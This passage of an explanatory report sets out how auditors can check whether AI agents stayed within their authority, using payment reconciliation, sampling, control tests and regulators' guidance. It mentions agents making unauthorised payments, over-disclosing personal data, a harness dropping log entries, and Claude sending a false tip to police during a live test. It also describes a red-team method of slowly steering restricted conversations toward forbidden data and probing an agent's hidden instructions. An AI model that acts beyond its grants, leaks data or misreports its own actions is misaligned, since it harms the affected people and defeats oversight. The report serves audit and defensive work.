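| Not shown to be authorised | The manager may have approved the new account, but the authorisation server lost that hour's records | The party with the burden loses the claim, but nobody treats the gap as proof of fraud |
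| Failure to keep records | The company deleted the approval too early, although the bank has a signed copy | The company answers for the deletion, but the payment remains authorised |

The Post Office treated unexplained shortfalls as theft, although the accounts could show at most that Horizon's figures did not match the cash in the branch. Similarly, a missing approval might justify refunding the manufacturer but not dismissing the clerk.

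The law could also give no effect to an action that lacks proof of authorisation. Arbel and colleagues propose this for companies that AI systems would run and humans would own. Each action by such a company would need a secure digital certificate, and without one the law would treat the company as not having acted. This could work for a contract, which a court can refuse to enforce, but it would do little for someone whose confidential file an agent had already emailed to a stranger.

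The penalty for missing records has to be separate from the result of the dispute. Suppose the manufacturer's customer is claiming €48,200, and the manufacturer's log would prove the customer right. If the customer has the burden of proof and the fine for deleting the log is €5,000, the manufacturer saves €43,200 by deleting it. If the manufacturer has the burden of proof and deletes the log, it loses the dispute and also pays the fine. A company that loses records by accident should not face the same fine, but it should still lose a claim it can no longer prove.

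## How can an auditor test whether agents stayed within their authority?

Auditors can't rely on complaints to find unauthorised actions, because many are small or look routine and are easy to miss. Supervisors in the US and Singapore have begun to describe what companies should be able to show about their agents, but most of this guidance is not binding.

### What supervisors outside the UK expect

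FINRA, the self-regulator for US broker-dealers, published its 2027 oversight report on 7 December. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA suggests giving agents narrow access to systems, and none to those that trade, make payments or change accounts. FINRA also suggests detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. A firm that follows this advice has less to prove, since an agent that can't reach a payment system can't make an unauthorised payment, but the firm still has to show that the agent lacks that access.

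FINRA was less specific a year earlier, when its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warned that agents may exceed a user's "actual or intended scope and authority" but left firms to consider how to track agents' actions and where to require human review. In January, a FINRA executive described the types of agent that firms were beginning to explore, including some that execute trades (Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*). The post creates no new requirements, and FINRA's existing rules apply to agents as they do to any other technology. A firm can therefore ignore the suggestions, but it must still have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business.

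The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) in July. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the framework covers what an agent may do, how a firm assesses an action before the agent takes it, and which records the firm keeps. Fintech News Singapore reports that firms would record each decision before the agent acts. This helps an auditor because a record made before the money moves is harder to fit to the result.

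SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a statement of what MAS expects. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS plans to finalise its proposed general guidelines on AI risk management soon, and that these will cover agents.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies in every industry, recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity and recording whether it acts independently or for a particular person. Companies should clearly record delegations of authority, and users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. These recommendations would help answer several of the five questions about the manufacturer's payment.

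IMDA also recommends preventing anyone from deleting records of an agent's failures so that audit trails stay complete, but this protects only what the harness has recorded.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted templates for documenting AI, but as Zhao points out, they cover only datasets and models and leave whole systems to future work. They therefore have no defined field for the approval step that decides whether an agent's payment goes through.

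Like the FCA's guidance in the UK, these documents mostly describe sensible controls. An auditor also needs a way to decide whether a company's statement about its agents is true.

### From a promise to a claim that someone can check

A company might claim that a person approves every payment its agent makes. Zhao considers such a claim auditable only if the company has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The claim "our agent is safe" is too vague to meet this standard.

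The approach adapts ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard. Before accepting a job under it, a practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence can be obtained.

Settling these points in advance stops the company from changing the claim once it knows the result. If the auditor finds an unapproved payment of €900, the company can't say that the policy only applied to payments above €1,000. The auditor can't invent a stricter policy afterwards either.

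For a claim that every action met a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

- **Supported** means that the records captured every action in scope and that each one met the policy.
- **Contradicted** means that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is a missing grant, the grant log must be complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued that grant.
- **Undecidable** covers everything else, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

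One proven breach is enough to contradict the claim, even if the company has lost half of its other records.

In Zhao's invented email case, these verdicts apply to five states of evidence. The agent's settings alone leave the claim undecidable, because they show that the agent could email anyone but not what it sent in March. The email with three matching records meets the policy. If the grant log is complete, the email with only a confirmation in the agent's interface contradicts the whole claim. The other two emails, one from the hour of lost server records and one missing from the agent's signed log, are undecidable.

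The firm originally stated that a person approves every external email, but the claim the auditor tested covers only emails with attachments, and one approval can cover several documents. A customer who reads that an auditor "supported" the claim could easily assume the auditor had supported the original statement. The auditor's report should therefore print the firm's public statement next to the tested claim.

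### One month of payments

Suppose the manufacturer claims that its payables agent made only authorised payments in March. Before looking at any records, the company and its auditor agree on the details:

| Element | Entry for the March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy | Payments policy, version 4: each payment must fall within a grant that a manager approved beforehand. The grant must list the receiving account and set a maximum amount and an expiry date |
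| Scope | Every payment the agent made from any company account between 1 and 31 March |
| Records and writers | Payment records, written by the bank; grants, written by the authorisation server; agent log, written by the harness |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if any payment by the agent has no valid grant and the grant log is complete; supported if the bank records cover every account the agent can use and every payment has a valid grant; otherwise undecidable |

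The auditor then works through the records:

1. **Check coverage.** The auditor lists every account, card and online wallet from which the agent could pay, and gets the records directly from the bank. The grant log has to go back further than March, because a manager could have issued a three-month grant in January.
2. **Match the bank's records to the agent's log.** The bank shows 1,204 payments from the agent's login. The auditor finds 1,201 of them in the log.
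3. **Match the log to the bank's records.** Each of the 1,201 entries in the log corresponds to one payment at the bank, so the harness has not invented any.
4. **Match the logged payments to grants.** The auditor compares the account number, amount and time of each payment with the grants in force. Valid grants cover 1,199 of the 1,201 logged payments.

Comparing the totals would not have been enough, because the bank and the log would also differ by three if the harness had left out five payments and invented two. An auditor can tell these cases apart only by matching the entries one by one, in both directions.

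The result looks like this:

| Payments | At the bank | In the agent's log | Valid grant | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,199 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met the policy |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | None found | Broke the policy, if the grant log is complete |
| 3 | Yes | No | Not yet traced | Undecided |

According to both the bank and the company's own log, the agent made the two payments that have no logged grant. Perhaps a grant expired on 20 March and the agent kept paying under it the next day. The payments contradict the claim unless the grant log is incomplete, which is the only remaining doubt.

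If the authorisation server lost some records in February, a valid grant for the two payments may have been among them. The auditor then cannot determine whether the payments were authorised or whether the claim is true. The auditor should report the lost records as a separate failure.

The three unlogged payments need more investigation, because the bank's record shows only that they came from the agent's login. The auditor could ask the bank which device or key sent each one, then search for a grant. The three might turn out quite differently:

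- A clerk used the agent's login to make the first payment. It falls outside the claim, but the shared login is a serious weakness.
- The agent made the second payment under a valid grant. The payment was authorised, and the harness failed to record it.
- The agent made the third payment without a grant, which adds another breach.

The two logged payments contradict the claim in all these cases, so the verdict would not change. The investigation still matters to the company because a dropped log entry and a borrowed login need different fixes.

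"Contradicted" is also a blunt verdict. A company with two bad payments gets the same result as one with 600, so the auditor should report the number and value of the exceptions too. The same three verdicts could also apply to a claim about a percentage, which goes beyond Zhao's definition:

| Share of payments claimed to have a valid grant | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99.5% | Supported | Even if all five exceptions are breaches, the share is 99.6% |
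| At least 99.7% | Undecidable | The share is between 99.6% and 99.8%, depending on the three unlogged payments |
| At least 99.9% | Contradicted | The two known breaches already reduce the share to 99.8% |

The two payments without a grant remain unauthorised whichever claim the company makes.

### Why a sample can miss all five

Auditors often test a sample instead of every transaction. Suppose the auditor draws 59 of the 1,204 bank payments at random and leaves 1,145 untested. The first of the five exceptions is among the untested payments with probability 1,145/1,204. If it is, 1,144 untested places remain out of 1,203 for the next exception, and so on:

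P(miss all five) = (1145/1204) × (1144/1203) × (1143/1202) × (1142/1201) × (1141/1200) ≈ 0.778

The sample misses all five exceptions about 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor would have to test about 540 of the payments, or 45%.

Drawing the sample from the agent's log is worse, because three payments are missing from the log. Even testing all 1,201 entries would not find them, so an auditor who tests for missing entries must start from the bank's records. A sample of 59 log entries would also miss both logged exceptions about 90% of the time.

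The number 59 comes from a common calculation. If 5% of payments were bad, the probability that 59 random payments would all be clean is:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If 5% of payments were unauthorised, the probability of finding none in a random sample of 59 would be just under 5%. With a sample of 58, it would be slightly above 5%. So 59 clean payments let the auditor say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of payments are unauthorised. But 5% of 1,204 payments is about 60, so the auditor could correctly report a clean sample while dozens of unauthorised payments remained in the accounts. To support a rate below 1% in a large set of payments, the auditor would need about 300 clean ones.

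A financial auditor may sometimes tolerate a rate of 5%, but it doesn't support a claim that every payment was authorised.

Since payments have exact amounts and account numbers, software can match all 1,204 of them. Sampling is more useful for questions that need judgement, such as whether an invoice was genuine or whether a manager reviewed a changed account properly. For those questions, the auditor can choose risky payments, such as those to new accounts or just below the €50,000 limit. The auditor will probably find more problems this way, but the confidence calculation no longer applies because it assumes a random sample.

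### Testing the controls on a running system

Reconciliation shows what the agent did in March. It doesn't show whether the controls would stop an unauthorised payment today, perhaps because the agent never attempted one. The auditor can find out by trying:

| Test | Expected result | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke a grant, then try a payment it covered | The payment service refuses | The service checks only the token's signature, so the token works until it expires |
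| Request €50,001 under a limit of €50,000 | The service refuses or asks for approval | The limit exists only in the agent's prompt |
| Keep the supplier's name and the amount, but change the account number | The service refuses or asks for new approval | The service compares only names |
| Compare the running agent with the approved version | The model, prompt, tools and approval settings all match | The vendor has replaced the model without telling the company |

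The revocation test should measure the delay as well as the result. If the auditor revokes the grant at 10:00 and the service still accepts payments at 10:50, the company's emergency stop takes at least 50 minutes to work. If the limit applies to a total, the auditor can repeat the limit test with two payments of €30,000, because a system that checks each payment separately will let both through.

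The auditor also has to know what stopped the payment. If the auditor asks the agent to pay €50,001 and the model declines, the auditor has not tested the payment service. A different prompt might lead the model to attempt the payment. The auditor should therefore also send the request directly to the payment service with the agent's credentials. IMDA similarly prefers access controls that block an agent from using a tool over prompts that tell it not to.

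Fixed blocks need only one test of each kind, as with the automated controls that financial auditors already benchmark, but the model's own behaviour needs many tests. IMDA recommends testing whether agents send actions for human approval when required, and repeating the tests with varied inputs. By the same sampling calculation, if the agent correctly asks for approval in all of 59 independent trials, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time on requests of that kind.

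For the version check, Zhao recommends matching identifiers in the agent's run records against the versions in force. The identifiers should cover the model, its tool descriptions, the approval step and the rules that decide which calls the system carries out. A version number on the vendor's website is weaker evidence because it doesn't show what ran on the company's account in March.

**Access to information** needs its own tests. IMDA describes how Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited. Knovel logged in to seven user accounts and tested their access to four areas of the business. From accounts with restricted access, the testers held long conversations with the agent that gradually moved towards forbidden subjects. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue.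 The testers then compared the agent's answers with those it gave authorised users to check for leaks.

They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them. An auditor could similarly send the manufacturer's agent a slightly wrong account number for a supplier and see whether it reveals the right one.

Agents can also disclose too much without being attacked. In trials by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent that filled in applications for social assistance often included personal details the application didn't need. Records of its reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant, or treated everything it had received as required. A test of spending limits or access rights would not have found this, because the agent was allowed to see the details and to submit the form.

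Software can scan an agent's configuration for unnecessary permissions, but even a perfect scan would show only what the agent could do, not what it did. Zhao tested one set of scanning rules on 1,187 configurations from six sources, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. The rules scored 0.654 overall, only slightly better than the 0.601 for flagging every configuration. Their scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the sources, and on two of them the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. A company that buys such a scanner should ask how it performs on agents like its own.

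Live tests can do harm. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police came from an automated test on real websites. Auditors should use a test copy of the system where possible, and send any real payments to an account the company controls. They should also check that every attempt, including the refused ones, appears in the expected records. If the auditor makes 20 attempts and the payment service's log shows 19, the log is too incomplete to support a claim about March.

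### Who pays for the test, and who runs it?

A computer can match 1,204 payments in seconds once the bank, the harness and the authorisation server all record the same reference for each payment. Most of the work is setting up the match and investigating payments that don't match. If differences in date formats or bank fees prevent 2% of the payments from matching, an employee has 24 to investigate, which takes eight hours at 20 minutes each.

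A poor matching rule would create far more work. At the false-alarm rate of the unadjusted *Hearsay* script, about 32%, the company would have about 387 false alarms and 129 hours of work. The actual rate should be lower because payments are easier to compare than coding sessions, but the company should test its matching rule on a past month's records before relying on it.

Not every agent justifies this effort. IMDA describes how the drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels by how freely they can act, with a light process for the lowest levels and a full technical review for the highest. A company could similarly do a monthly reconciliation for an agent that makes payments and a yearly test for one that only drafts reports. A bakery whose agent places 30 orders a month can compare its bank statement with its approvals by hand.

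Zhao does not address the auditor's independence, which could affect the verdict as much as the records do. A company that writes its own claim can make it so narrow that it is almost certain to pass, and an auditor who wants to keep the client may not object. For example, the manufacturer could limit its claim to payments above €10,000 after noticing that most of its problems involved smaller payments. Regulators could prevent this by setting the minimum scope of claims for common kinds of agents.

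Auditors should not test their own work either. US law generally bars the auditors of listed companies from designing or implementing their clients' financial information systems. A firm that built the manufacturer's payables agent, or wrote its approval rules, would have an incentive to conclude that they worked.

Internal auditors can run the monthly match, since they know the systems and can investigate quickly. But the grant log usually comes from the company's own IT department, so an outside auditor should watch the export or extract the data directly.

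### An untested method

Nobody has yet shown that auditors can use this method reliably, and Zhao says it is untested. The proofs don't show that a busy auditor will notice a gap in the grant log or recognise two records of the same payment.

The *Hearsay* experiments are somewhat encouraging, but they tested a script on coding tasks and looked for false records rather than missing permissions. In a business, a script would also have to handle bank holidays, refunds, currency conversions and managers' approvals by telephone.

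Zhao proposes a trial that starts with complete records containing known violations. The researchers would delete some fields or entries, remove the independent record in some cases, and sign the shortened log again so that its seal looked intact. They would count how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often auditors correctly answered "undecidable", and how often auditors wrongly declared a claim contradicted. They would also time each check.

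The trial should give the same records to several auditors working separately. If half of them call the grant log complete and the other half don't, the three verdicts are less objective than they appear. The trial should also include both auditors the company pays and auditors it doesn't, because a client who wanted "supported" won't welcome an honest "undecidable".
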